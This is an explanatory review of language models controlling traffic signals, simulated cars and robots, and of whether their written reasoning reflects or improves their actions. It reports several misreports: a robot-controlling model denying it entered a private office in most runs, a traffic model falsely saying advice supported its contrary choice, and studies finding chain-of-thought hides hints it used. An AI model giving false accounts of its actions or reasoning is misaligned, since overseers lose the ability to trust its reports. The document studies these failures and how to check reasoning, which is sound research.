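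Another result suggests that seeing and reasoning are partly separate abilities. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on simulated images raised its score on questions about time in real footage from 34% to 50%, but lowered its score on counting vehicles from 63% to 51%.

### Twenty-two cars on a ring

Models can also fail when they are given exact numbers and don't have to perceive anything. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (Qi and Guan, 2026) simulated 22 cars on a circular road 230 metres long. The simulation copied a 2008 experiment in which people told to drive at about 30 km/h produced stop-and-go waves without any obstacle on the road.

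GLM-4-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, controlled every car through separate requests. Each request gave the car's speed, the gap to the car ahead, the closing speed and the trend over the past five seconds. The prompt described a steady driver who aims for roughly 30 km/h, does not need to be precise and must never hit the car ahead. The model wrote its reasoning and chose how much to speed up or slow down, by up to 2 m/s. Ordinary code then limited the acceleration and braked in emergencies. In a run of 300 simulated seconds, the model made 600 decisions for each car and 13,200 in total.

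Ten seconds into one run, the model made these decisions for three cars, all travelling at 8.3 m/s:

| Car | Gap ahead | Closing speed | Conclusion | Speed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.47 m | 0.06 m/s | slow slightly to match the car ahead | −0.1 m/s |
| 2 | 5.21 m | 0.43 m/s | slow slightly to match the car ahead | −0.1 m/s |
| 3 | 5.01 m | 0.30 m/s | speed up slightly to reach the target | +0.5 m/s |

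Car 3 had the smallest gap and was already at the target speed, since 8.3 m/s is about 30 km/h. The model sped it up while slowing down car 2, which was directly ahead of it. All three answers mentioned keeping a safe or comfortable gap, and all three actions matched their reasoning, so a program that checked each answer for coherence would have passed them all.

In 107 of the 600 decision cycles, at least one pair of cars with similar gaps and closing speeds got opposite instructions. The share of inconsistent decisions may be lower, because 22 cars form 231 pairs in every cycle and one mismatched pair is enough to count a cycle. The comparison also ignores the cars' own speeds, and a slow car may have good reason to speed up where a fast one should brake.

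### How small differences became a traffic jam

Qi and Guan explain the jam with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following another car, which also forms part of their safety code. The gap that a driver needs under this formula is

$$s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

where $v$ is the car's speed and $\Delta v$ the speed at which it is closing on the car ahead. The study uses a minimum gap $s_0$ of 0.5 metres, a time margin $T$ of 0.3 seconds, and values of 3.0 and 2.5 m/s² for acceleration $a$ and braking $b$.

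At 8.33 m/s with no closing speed, the car needs a gap of 3.0 metres. Evenly spaced cars on the ring have gaps of about 6 metres, leaving about 3 metres to spare. Each extra metre per second of closing speed shrinks the actual gap by a metre every second and raises the required gap by 1.5 metres. In one run, the worst-affected gap shrank from 5.8 to 4.4 metres within 5.4 seconds, and the car then braked hard. The cars behind then had to brake too, and the wave of braking travelled backwards around the ring at about 19 km/h, close to the 20 km/h in the human experiment.

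With the model in control, the cars averaged 5.44 m/s. Cars that used only the formula averaged 7.81 m/s and kept an almost constant speed. At this density, the lower speed would cut the number of cars passing a given point from about 2,690 to 1,870 an hour, a loss of 30%.

The effect depended on how crowded the ring was and how many of the cars the model drove.

| Cars on the ring | Even gap | Model-driven cars at which flow broke down |
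|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.5 m | none, even with all 10 |
| 14 | 11.9 m | about 11 |
| 18 | 8.3 m | about 9 |
| 22 | 6.0 m | about 5 |

Qi and Guan do not claim that the model improved traffic flow. On the emptiest ring, the cars it drove averaged 8.22 m/s, close to the target, so it did little harm there. On the fullest ring, runs with only two model-driven cars averaged a little over 7.88 m/s, about 1% faster than the formula alone. With five model-driven cars, 6 of 11 runs ended in congestion, and with six, all 10 did.

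These thresholds should not be applied to real roads. With 27% model-driven cars, all ten runs on the smaller ring became fully congested, but none of the three runs did after Qi and Guan doubled the ring's length and the number of cars.

They also tried to reproduce the waves with cars driven by formulas, adding random noise, delays or differences between drivers, but none of these came close. Lowering the model's temperature setting from 0.6 to 0.1 did not remove the waves and reduced the spread of speeds only from 2.12 to 1.97 m/s.

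Qi and Guan conclude that persistent differences between the model's choices cause the jam. That is plausible, but the comparison with the formula doesn't isolate this cause. The formula also damps small disturbances well, and the model may drive poorly even when it is consistent. Giving all the model-driven cars the same target speed would help separate these explanations, but Qi and Guan leave that test to future work. They also tested only one model and one prompt, which asked for relaxed driving.

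The cars never collided when the full safety code was active. In a single run with most of it switched off, the simulator recorded 7,848 collisions, presumably because it counted the same overlap many times. The safety code evidently kept the cars apart, rather than the model's repeated statements about safe gaps.

### A humanoid robot and ten tasks

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, describes a test in which much newer models controlled a simulated Unitree G1. This humanoid robot has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks range from playing a toy piano to loading a dishwasher.

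Each model first practises a task in five episodes and keeps the notes and code it writes, so the test isn't strictly zero-shot, although the model's parameters do not change. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. An episode scores 100 for full success and less for partial progress.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 on average and succeeded fully in 61 of its 100 episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 with 43 successes, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 53.7 with 41.

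The results varied between tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, and most models played the full melody on the piano in most episodes. Astra also succeeded every time at adding a number on an abacus and at fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and they put no laundry in the washing machine.

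This pattern suggests that working out what to do was often easier than doing it. Putting clothes into a drum takes no difficult inference, while the piano and the abacus require the model to work out an answer before the robot acts. The scores alone do not show whether a failure came from a misjudged position or a poor grip, since either leaves the dish outside the rack.

Tests with simpler robots show individual failures in more detail. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes an October 2026 simulated contest between four models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In one task, one model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly. After the researchers added a hint to hold it by the handles, the robot lifted it with both hands. The model either did not know or did not use the simple fact that a pot should be held by its handles.

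Missing feedback caused a different kind of error. With all its information, the system put a block into a box in all four layouts tested. Without a record of earlier steps, it succeeded in two, and in the other two it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it. When the researchers instead removed information on how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6. LLMLight can work without a history because the queues already reflect its past choices, but a single view of a block above a box may not show that the last attempt failed.

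### What the model sees and what it controls

Turning images into text first does not necessarily make control easier. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot. The model succeeded in 90% of attempts at a harder object-selection test when it controlled the robot from images, but in only 25% of attempts at a simpler test when it chose ready-made movements from text descriptions. Both the observations and the available actions differed between the two conditions, so the result does not show which mattered more.

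Before the November humanoid test, Anthropic had also found that its models' performance depended on the interface. The models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but they could complete navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a trained controller or had simple tools for orientation.

Robot control is improving so quickly that these scores will soon be out of date. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), general language models took the top two places in the company's ranking of robot controllers in November, ahead of systems built for robots. In August, the best system succeeded in at least four out of five attempts on a quarter of the tasks in five benchmarks. By November, the best system did so on 43%. Playground also reports that robots remain slow and most tasks on real robots are still unsolved.

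*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison between described and perceived scenes. The study presented five recent Claude models with six everyday situations, first in writing and then in simulations where the models controlled a robot. The models nearly always acted safely and honestly in the written versions, but they often failed to understand their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

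These figures show that a model can give the right answer about a situation in words and still act wrongly when it has to recognise that situation itself. They are not estimates of how often a robot would fail in a home, because Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to provoke failures.

Some of the failures had causes other than poor perception. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had.

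## Does the written reasoning determine the action, and does it improve it?

The robot controller that denied entering a private office gave a false account of what it had done. The reasoning a model writes before an action can also mislead. It may be false, the action may not match it (a failure of coherence), or it may be true and match the action but have had no influence on it.

The table shows each failure separately, using invented answers for the junction with queues of 5 (ETWT), 0 (ELWL), 2 (NTST) and 7 (NLSL).

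| Failure | Written reasoning | Phase chosen | What led to the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "NLSL has seven queued cars, the most." | NLSL | the comparison in the text |
| Truth | "NLSL has nine queued cars, the most." | NLSL | the comparison in the text |
| Coherence | "NLSL has seven queued cars, the most. ETWT is next with five." | ETWT | copying the last phase mentioned |
| Influence | "NLSL has seven queued cars, the most." | NLSL | a habit of picking the last phase on the list |

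The miscount does no harm here because NLSL still has the longest queue, but the incoherent answer keeps seven cars at a red light. The log shows no error in the answer whose reasoning did not influence the action. That flaw does harm only later, when another phase has the longest queue and the model still picks NLSL.

Researchers usually ask whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the action. This is slightly stricter than asking whether the reasoning influenced the action. In the incoherent answer, the text did influence the choice, since the model would have chosen differently without the sentence about ETWT, but a reader could not tell that from the text.

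Someone reading a log can find false claims and contradictions in a model's reasoning. The log doesn't record whether that reasoning influenced the answer, so testing for influence requires changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Removing one step at a time

Zhao and colleagues built a test of this kind into the training of ProcessLight. They give a model a prompt and six steps of reasoning, which cover the phases, local queues, downstream roads, neighbouring junctions, recent trends and fairness. They record the probability the model gives each signal phase as the next token (a unit of text that the model produces in one go). Then they remove only one step and record the probabilities again. Each phase has its own token, so the model doesn't have to write an answer.

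They measure the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$b = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a p_a \log_2\frac{p_a}{m_a} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_a q_a \log_2\frac{q_a}{m_a}, \qquad m_a = \frac{p_a+q_a}{2}$$

Here $p_a$ is the probability of phase $a$ with all the steps, $q_a$ is its probability with one step removed, and $m_a$ is the average of the two. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if the two sets have no phase in common. Each step $k$ then gets a share of the total,

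$$I^k = \frac{b^k}{\sum_u b^u + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the reasoning has only three steps, with these invented probabilities:

| Text given to the model | ETWT | ELWL | NTST | NLSL | Divergence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three steps | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | – | – |
| Without the list of phases | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0 | 0% |
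| Without the queue comparison | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.131 | 90% |
| Without the waiting times | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.015 | 10% |

For the queue comparison, the averages $m_a$ are 0.25, 0.075, 0.075 and 0.60. The first sum in the formula is 0.141 and the second is 0.120, and half their total is 0.131. Without this step, the model no longer ranks NLSL above ETWT.

A large divergence is evidence of influence, because only the reasoning has changed. Zhao and colleagues sorted their samples into five groups by the traffic factor that decided the best phase. The step about that factor generally had the largest share, as it should.

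A low score is much harder to interpret. In Zhao and colleagues' sample answer, four of the six steps give reasons to choose ELWL: its pressure, queue, worsening trend and time since its last green. If one of these steps is removed, the other three still support ELWL, as does the prompt, which names it as the phase with the highest pressure. Each step could therefore score close to zero even if removing all four would change the model's choice.

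The test also misses influence that passes through later steps. Suppose the queue comparison led the writer to conclude, three steps later, that NLSL was urgent. Removing the comparison leaves that conclusion in place, because the model does not rewrite the rest of the reasoning.

Each step's share is its divergence divided by the total, so the shares don't show how much the reasoning matters overall. If every divergence in the table were a thousand times smaller, no single step would noticeably affect the choice, but the queue comparison would still have a share of about 90%. Zhao and colleagues publish only the shares. Scoring each prompt once more with all six steps removed would show how much the steps matter together. This would be cheap, since their 21,000 scoring runs, seven for each of 3,000 prompts, took 1.5 hours on one graphics card and cost about $1.20.

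DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the six steps to fit a phase that simulations had already selected. The probabilities came from Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model that had been briefly trained on similar examples. The scores therefore show how Qwen responds to another model's reasoning, which may differ from how much it relies on its own.

A reasoning step that influences the action doesn't necessarily improve it. For example, a false claim that the NLSL queue is empty could change the action probabilities more than any true statement in the answer.

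### When a model misreports its reasons

*CoLLMLight* (Yuan, Lai and Liu, 2026) describes a controller that sends a language model two kinds of request. In the first, the model reasons at length about a junction, its neighbours and their recent history, and the program stores the resulting advice. In the second, the model receives this advice with the latest counts and chooses a phase after a brief analysis. Yuan and colleagues trained a model for this system and also ran untrained ones in it.

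In one published case from New York, long queues stood in the through lanes from the north and the west, and the road beyond the northern lane was full. Untrained Llama 3.1 8B advised a green light for ETWT (the east and west through lanes) or NLSL (the north and south left-turn lanes). It then contradicted this advice by choosing NTST (the north and south through lanes), which would send more cars towards the blockage, and falsely claimed that the advice "directly supports this decision".

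CoLLMLight's training nevertheless uses a similar self-report. When the model chooses a phase, it also rates the advice as useful or not, and the rating affects the reward. Running the same decision without the advice would better test whether the advice made a difference.

Human approval of a model's reasoning also doesn't show that the model used it to choose the action, because readers can judge only whether the argument is sound and fits the action. Four transport researchers scored 100 outputs from the trained CoLLMLight model and gave it 4.74 out of 5 for valid reasoning and 4.59 for consistency. Lai and colleagues showed five decisions by their trained model to four traffic police officers, nine drivers and two AI specialists, who all approved of the reasoning and the actions.

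Research outside control also gives reason to doubt that written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then asked again with the two swapped. Models sometimes contradicted themselves by giving the same answer both times, with a plausible argument for each. This was much rarer in the best reasoning models of the time than in small models such as GPT-4o-mini. A controller that compares queues does the same kind of task, although neither study tested a controller.

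### Virtual Traffic Police with and without reasoning

Written reasoning could improve a model's actions even if it doesn't reliably show how the model chose them. The simplest test is to run the same controller with and without the reasoning. *Virtual Traffic Police* includes such a comparison for a language model that adjusts the lane weights of a conventional controller after an incident.

The researchers simulated one large junction for an hour at two levels of traffic. They used two conventional controllers, MaxPressure and model predictive control (MPC), and two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and ChatGPT-4o. Of the two prompts, one described only the task and the incident, and the other added instructions to reason step by step and some reminders. Neither prompt included records of past incidents.

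When a car accident blocked a whole approach, the prompts with and without reasoning instructions produced identical delays in all eight combinations of controller, traffic level and model. The results were mixed for road maintenance, which blocked only some lanes. The table gives the average delay per vehicle in seconds, first without the reasoning instructions and then with them.

| Controller and traffic | No language model | DeepSeek-V3 | ChatGPT-4o |
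|---|---|---|---|
| MaxPressure, heavy | 140.2 | 139.4 → 139.2 | 139.4 → 139.4 |
| MaxPressure, moderate | 28.5 | 27.5 → 27.8 | 27.5 → 27.5 |
| MPC, heavy | 135.9 | 136.9 → 126.6 | 124.8 → 136.9 |
| MPC, moderate | 54.8 | 59.8 → 55.2 | 59.8 → 59.8 |

Delay fell in three cases, rose in two and stayed the same in three. All three improvements came from DeepSeek-V3, and delay fell by an average of 0.3 seconds across the eight cases. These figures do not support the researchers' claims that reasoning has a consistent advantage and is essential. With MPC in moderate traffic, all four versions did worse than MPC without a language model.

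Many of the delays match to a hundredth of a second, probably because the models arrived at the same lane weights. Chance may explain the largest changes, because the researchers set the randomness of the output high and the paper reports one figure per case. ChatGPT-4o's loss of 12 seconds could therefore come from a single answer that would have been different on another try.

The reasoning instructions helped slightly in one printed example. A lane was completely closed, so its weight should have been zero. The model set the weight to 0.7 without the instructions and to 0.5 with them. It reached zero only when it could also read records of past incidents, one of which stated that a blocked lane should get zero. The model seems to have lacked knowledge that reasoning alone didn't supply.

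A second set of tests, with ambulances and slow elderly pedestrians, produced much larger differences. With MaxPressure in heavy traffic and no language model, 30% of elderly pedestrians finished crossing on green. That share fell to 4% with DeepSeek-V3 and the short prompt, and rose to 84% the first time the full system encountered the situation. For ChatGPT-4o, the figures were 16% and 98%. Ambulance delay under the same conditions fell from 65 to 5 seconds with DeepSeek-V3, but only from 71.5 to 71.0 seconds with ChatGPT-4o.

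These results do not show the effect of reasoning alone, because the full system can also consult past incidents and the researchers did not test reasoning without retrieval. At the first encounter, the database held three accidents and three cases of road maintenance, so it had no record involving an ambulance or a pedestrian. However, the records explain how a change in a lane's capacity should affect the controller's settings, which could help with any incident.

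Retrieval does not affect the road-maintenance table, but the longer prompt in that comparison includes instructions to identify the affected lanes and match them to the right settings, so any benefit may come from this guidance and not from the reasoning. The short prompt also leaves the model free to reason, and chat models often write out steps without being asked. A cleaner test would give the model the same guidance in both conditions but require an immediate answer in one.

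### Longer reasoning on small and large networks

Yuan and colleagues ran their trained model with and without its long reasoning stage. Without that stage, the model still wrote a brief analysis before choosing a phase. The table gives average travel times.

| Network | Junctions | With long reasoning (s) | Without (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 1 | 196 | 1,000 | 1,155 |
| New York 2 | 196 | 1,345 | 1,477 |
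| Jinan | 12 | 268 | 267 |
| Hangzhou | 16 | 309 | 309 |

Removing the long reasoning made trips 15% and 10% longer in New York but made no meaningful difference in the two smaller networks, Jinan and Hangzhou. Yuan and colleagues explain that junctions are farther apart in those two networks, so current counts matter more there than history.

The New York result does not isolate the effect of reasoning either. The model receives the recent history only in the long-reasoning stage, so removing that stage also removes the history, and the loss could come from missing information, missing reasoning, or both. In another test, Yuan and colleagues removed the history from the prompts and got the same two travel times as in the test that removed the stage, 1,155.1 and 1,477.3 seconds, which suggests that both tables come from the same runs. A fair comparison would include the history in the short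 request too.

The same uncertainty affects untrained models. Llama 3.1 8B did better in CoLLMLight than in LLMLight on all four data sets, with travel times 5% to 15% shorter. CoLLMLight gave it more time to reason, but also supplied data on neighbouring junctions and past phases. Zhao and colleagues credit step-by-step reasoning when untrained Qwen2.5-3B beats an 8-billion-parameter model trained for LLMLight, but their prompt also supplies more information than LLMLight's.

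Models built for long reasoning have no clear advantage in ordinary traffic. In CoLLMLight, R1-8B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, produced longer travel times than Llama 3.1 8B on all four data sets. In another study, the full DeepSeek-R1 only matched GPT-4o-mini. But higher reasoning effort greatly helped GPT-5.6 Sol on the hard Petri-net puzzles, where a model must follow many possible sequences of events. Long reasoning probably helps most when the answer depends on several interacting facts, such as a full road two junctions away.

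### The cost in time

Written reasoning also delays the action. GPT-4 took 8.6 seconds for one junction in LLMLight, and the trained model in *A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts* averaged 9.1 seconds on one graphics card for batches that averaged fewer than three junctions. That model's answers averaged 356 tokens, or about 39 tokens a second for each junction, so shorter answers would reduce the delay.

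Part of this delay does not hold up traffic, because the controller does not need the next phase until the 5 seconds of yellow and red are over. An 8.6-second answer must therefore rely on cars counted 3.6 seconds before the green ends. *Virtual Traffic Police* assumes that a lane with a green light can release 1,800 cars an hour, or one every two seconds. At that rate, about four cars leave the two lanes of a phase between the count and the end of the green. GPT-4 took 13 seconds to answer for 20 junctions at once, which lengthens that gap to 8 seconds, enough for eight cars to leave.

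Suppose ETWT has the green light, and the program counts eight cars queued there and seven in NLSL. The model chooses ETWT again because eight is more than seven, but the ETWT queue clears before the current green ends. The model's reasoning matched the counts, agreed with the action and influenced it, but the choice was still wrong.

Old counts overstate the queue for whichever phase has the green light, so they bias the controller towards repeating that phase. A few lines of code could reduce the bias by subtracting expected departures from the counts before they go into the prompt. Correcting for an accident or an ambulance that appears after the count would be harder.

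### Reasoning between decisions

CoLLMLight reduces the delay by moving the long reasoning out of the decision. While the model reasons about the current situation, the program requests the next phase using the latest stored advice and fresh counts. The model answers this short request in about 110 tokens. On two A800 graphics cards, the trained model took 1.0 seconds for one junction and 2.5 seconds for ten, well within the 5 seconds of yellow and red. A trained LLMLight model of the same size took 3.6 and 5.1 seconds in the same test.

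The advice is always somewhat out of date, so it is more useful when it includes conditions. In the New York case above, CoLLMLight's trained model advised NTST if the road beyond the northern lane was clear and ETWT otherwise. The latest counts then showed that the road was full, and the model chose ETWT. Advice that named only one phase would have made it harder for the model to adapt.

Yuan and colleagues also tested late advice, delaying it by one extra decision with a probability of 50%. Average travel time rose from 1,000 to 1,018 seconds on New York 1 and from 1,345 to 1,380 seconds on New York 2. Removing the long-reasoning stage increased it much more, so old advice was still useful. The test kept the counts up to date, and old counts might have done more harm.

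The trained model also varies how much it writes. Its reasoning is short when it sees few vehicles and longer when it sees many, while untrained Llama 3.1 8B and R1-8B write about the same amount in all conditions. To teach this, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o write reasoning of different lengths for each traffic situation, and kept the shortest version that led to the best phase in simulation. They then trained the model further with the reward

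$$R = r\left[\beta\left(1-\frac{L}{L_{\max}}\right)+(1-\beta)\,U\right]$$

where $r$ is 1 for the best phase and −1 for any other, $L$ is the length of the reasoning, $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length, and $U$ is the model's own rating of the advice, 0 or 1. The weight $\beta$ is 0.5.

If the model rates the advice as useful, the reward for a right phase is 0.875 when the reasoning is a quarter of the maximum length and 0.625 when it is three quarters. For a wrong phase, the rewards are −0.875 and −0.625. The formula therefore encourages shorter reasoning in situations the model handles well and longer reasoning in those it gets wrong.

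After both stages of training, the average length of the reasoning on New York 1 fell from 809 tokens to 484, and travel time fell from 1,197 seconds to 1,000. In Jinan, the reasoning fell from 1,199 tokens to 691, and travel time from 281 seconds to 268. These results show that a controller can perform better while writing much less, but the shorter reasoning may not have caused the faster trips, because training also improved the choice of phase.

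## How can reasoning steps be checked, and does training on the checks help?

CoLLMLight's training relies partly on the model's own ratings of its advice, and those ratings can be wrong. Other researchers have checked the reasoning from outside the model. They asked people to review it, had a second model criticise it, compared several answers to the same prompt, or tested individual claims against the sensor data. Some then trained a model on the results.

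### Human review

In the LLMLight study, 15 people approved of the reasoning behind decisions made by LightGPT, the models that Lai and colleagues trained for signal control. All 15 reviewed the same five decisions, which are too few to estimate an error rate. A model that gets 20% of its decisions wrong would still get all five right about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), however many people reviewed them.

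Reviewers can also miss errors. In one of the approved scenarios, LightGPT listed these counts:

| Phase | Queued | Approaching |
|---|---|---|
| ETWT | 0 | 3 |
| ELWL | 6 | 2 |
| NTST | 9 | 8 |
| NLSL | 2 | 5 |

The model chose NTST, which is correct under the queue rule. But it also wrote that NLSL had fewer queued and approaching vehicles than the other phases, although ETWT had fewer of both. In another approved answer, it wrote that NLSL would do the least to relieve congestion, although three cars were queuing for NLSL and none for ETWT. Neither error affected the choice, which may be why the reviewers accepted both answers. Their approval shows that the explanations were plausible, even though both contained false statements.

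Human review is more useful when the reviewers can change the decision. Zou and colleagues describe such an arrangement for their trained model, Traffic-R1, at ten junctions in a large Chinese city. A conventional program forecasts the next day's traffic from 30 days of data, Traffic-R1 drafts a signal plan, and officials review and revise it before it takes effect. For six weeks, the city alternated weekly between this system and its usual one, in which people write the plans. The average queue in busy hours was 31.3 with Traffic-R1 and 34.5 without it, and staff time fell from over two hours to over half an hour. The study does not report how many plans the officials changed, so the model's contribution cannot be separated from theirs.

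Nobody can review reasoning this way when a controller needs an answer every 15 or 30 seconds, so the remaining checks are automatic.

### A second model as critic

HeraldLight, the system in *A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts*, uses ChatGPT to check the answers of Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model that controls traffic signals. When the smaller model's answer fails, ChatGPT writes a corrected version and scores both. Training then makes the smaller model more likely to give answers like the corrected one.

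On the second Hangzhou data set, outputs counted as hallucinations fell from 558 of 6,048 (9.2%) to 9 of 5,525 (0.16%). Traffic improved much less. Adding the critic to a model that had already learned from examples cut average travel time from 303.6 to 297.9 seconds, about 2%, and the average queue from 154.1 to 153.5.

The study's broad definition of hallucination, which includes repetitive output, explains part of this gap. An answer that repeats a sentence can still name the best phase, in which case removing the repetition doesn't help drivers. A fluent answer that gets one queue wrong may not meet the definition.

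The study doesn't report how often the critic was wrong. A second model can miss the first one's errors, especially if both were trained on similar text, and it can mark a correct answer as wrong. It is useful for finding suspicious answers, but someone still has to check a sample of its verdicts against the facts.

### Agreement between repeated answers

If a model gives different answers to the same prompt, some must be worse than others. Jacob and colleagues use this in OracleTSC, which samples eight answers for each traffic state during training and counts how many give each signal phase. They compare only the phases, because two answers can explain the same choice in different words.

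The controller carries out the first of the eight answers. Its agreement score is

$$p_j = \frac{e^{n_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{n_k/\tau}}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of answers that chose phase $j$, and the sum runs over all phases. The setting $\tau$ determines how strongly the score favours the majority. Suppose that five answers choose NLSL, two choose ETWT, one chooses NTST and none chooses ELWL.

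| Scoring | Score if the first answer is NLSL | Score if it is ETWT |
|---|---|---|
| Simple share of the answers | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| $\tau = 2$ | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| $\tau = 1$ | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| $\tau$ close to 0 | 1 | 0 |

Agreement measures how consistently the model gives the same answer, even if that answer is bad. If ChatGPT-3.5 always looked for the phase with the fewest cars, all eight of its answers would be ELWL and the score would be nearly perfect, even though consistently choosing this way jams the toy junction. The score also means little when the model's randomness is set to zero, because the eight answers would be nearly identical whether or not they were right.

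Jacob and colleagues therefore pay the agreement score only when the queue has shrunk by more than a threshold, which they call a hurdle. The full reward is

$$R = (Q_{\text{before}} - Q_{\text{after}}) - H + w\,A$$

where $Q$ is the queue, $H$ is the hurdle and $w$ is a weight. $A$ is the agreement score if the queue shrank by more than $H$, and zero otherwise. Take a hurdle of 3, a weight of 1 and $\tau$ close to 0. A majority choice that shortens the queue by five vehicles earns 5 − 3 + 1 = 3. A unanimous choice that lengthens it by two earns −2 − 3 + 0 = −5, so the model gains nothing from being confident. Even an action that shortens the queue by two vehicles earns −1. The hurdle is there because most actions change the queue only slightly, and rewarding every small improvement taught the model to settle for small improvements.

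The next table shows how each part of the reward affected Llama3-8B at a single junction in Hangzhou with eight possible phases and a decision every ten seconds.

| Reward used in training | Travel time (s) | Queue |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 595 | 139 |
| Change in queue only | 391 | 117 |
| Change in queue and agreement | 204 | 71 |
| Change in queue and hurdle | 175 | 57 |
| All three | 147 | 46 |

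Agreement clearly helped, but these results don't show that it alone was responsible. The bonus depends on a shorter queue, so it also gives the model an extra reward for good outcomes. A useful comparison would have been a bonus for any good outcome, whether or not the eight answers agreed.

The fully trained model beat MaxPressure, which took 304 seconds at this junction. Two conventional reinforcement learning controllers took about 105 seconds. Jacob and colleagues aim to improve controllers that explain their decisions, and do not claim to beat the conventional ones.

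### Comparing claims with the sensor data

In the strongest of these checks, a program compares ProcessLight's claims with the traffic data. Zhao and colleagues make this possible by having ProcessLight write its claims, up to three in each reasoning step, in a fixed notation.

A step can be true and still miss the point, so the program also compares it with a list of reference claims. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger model that serves as teacher, prepared this list in advance for each step. The score of step $k$ is

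$$r^k = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if any claim in the step is false} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\text{number of reference claims matched}}{\text{number of reference claims}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose that, for the junction with queues of 5 (ETWT), 0 (ELWL), 2 (NTST) and 7 (NLSL), the teacher listed three reference claims: NLSL has the longest queue, its queue is 7, and its queue is longer than ETWT's. Four possible steps would score as follows.

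| Claims in the step | Score |
|---|---|
| All three reference claims | 1 |
| NLSL has the longest queue; its queue is 7 | 0.67 |
| ELWL has the shortest queue | 0 |
| NLSL has the longest queue; its queue is 7; the ETWT queue is 4 | −1 |

A step loses all credit if it contains one false claim, even about a detail that doesn't affect the choice. This is harsh, but it stops the model from scoring points by mixing good claims with invented ones. Irrelevant true claims get no credit, so the model can't raise its score by padding.

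The third row shows how ChatGPT-3.5's inverted reasoning would look in this notation. The claim is true, so the step scores 0 instead of −1, and a separate reward for the chosen phase has to penalise the mistake.

The published sample answer from ProcessLight has a subtler gap of the same kind. Its step on neighbouring junctions correctly states that two cars are queuing in a left-turn lane at the western neighbour, and concludes that this allows cars to leave. The final choice is ELWL. According to the prompt, only the movements WT and NL lead to the western neighbour, and ELWL releases neither. The program would accept the claim about the queue, although it has no bearing on whether ELWL's cars can leave. The same answer states that no movement has waited ten minutes or more. This is true, since the longest average wait is 0.8 minutes, but the surrounding text refers to a ten-minute threshold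 that is not in any of the prompt's five decision rules.

Ten of the 18 claims in the sample answer repeat a number from the prompt. Checking these claims can catch a misread queue, which is a common error. The program does not check the ordinary sentences that draw conclusions from the numbers, such as whether a downstream queue of five cars is "manageable".

The teacher's list reflects one model's argument for a known answer, so if claims are scored by matching them with that list, a different argument with equally true claims could score zero.

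Zhao and colleagues also tested the checking program's reliability. They collected eight answers to each of 100 prompts and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge the program's handling of them. By that model's judgement, the program was correct 99.8% of the time when extracting claims, 96.9% when matching them with the reference list, and 97.3% when judging their truth. If errors in the three stages are independent, all three are correct about 94% of the time. The same model had supplied the reference claims, so a human check of some of its verdicts would make these figures more convincing.

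The method also needs structured data. It suits a junction where the prompt is a table of counts, because code can check claims against the table. A written accident report or a camera image contains no such table. Zhao and colleagues also name the work of building the fixed steps and matching rules as a limitation.

### A test with planted errors

Training on outcomes alone can reward false reasoning, because it makes all the steps in an answer more likely or all of them less likely, depending on the final choice. If a model misreads a queue but still picks the best phase, ordinary reinforcement learning makes the misreading more likely in future. It also makes true steps less likely when the final choice is bad.

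Zhao and colleagues measured how often steps get the wrong sign. They had Qwen2.5-3B write answers for 100 traffic states, then planted errors in the answers by reversing true claims and by replacing the final choice with a worse phase. DeepSeek-V4-Pro labelled each step as correct or incorrect. The sign was wrong for 22% of the steps under outcome-only scoring and for none when the scoring included the step checks.

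The perfect result is less impressive than it looks, because a reversed claim is the kind of error the check can detect. If NLSL has a longer queue than ETWT in the data, the opposite claim is false by definition. The test did not include missing constraints, inverted goals or unsupported conclusions in ordinary prose. On answers without planted errors, the program's truth test was right 97.3% of the time.

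The 22% figure also depends on how the researchers placed the errors. If every step of an answer is false and the phase is wrong too, outcome-only scoring correctly gives every step a minus sign. It assigns wrong signs only when an answer mixes good and bad parts, and nobody has published how common such answers are in real training.

### Training by copying and ranking

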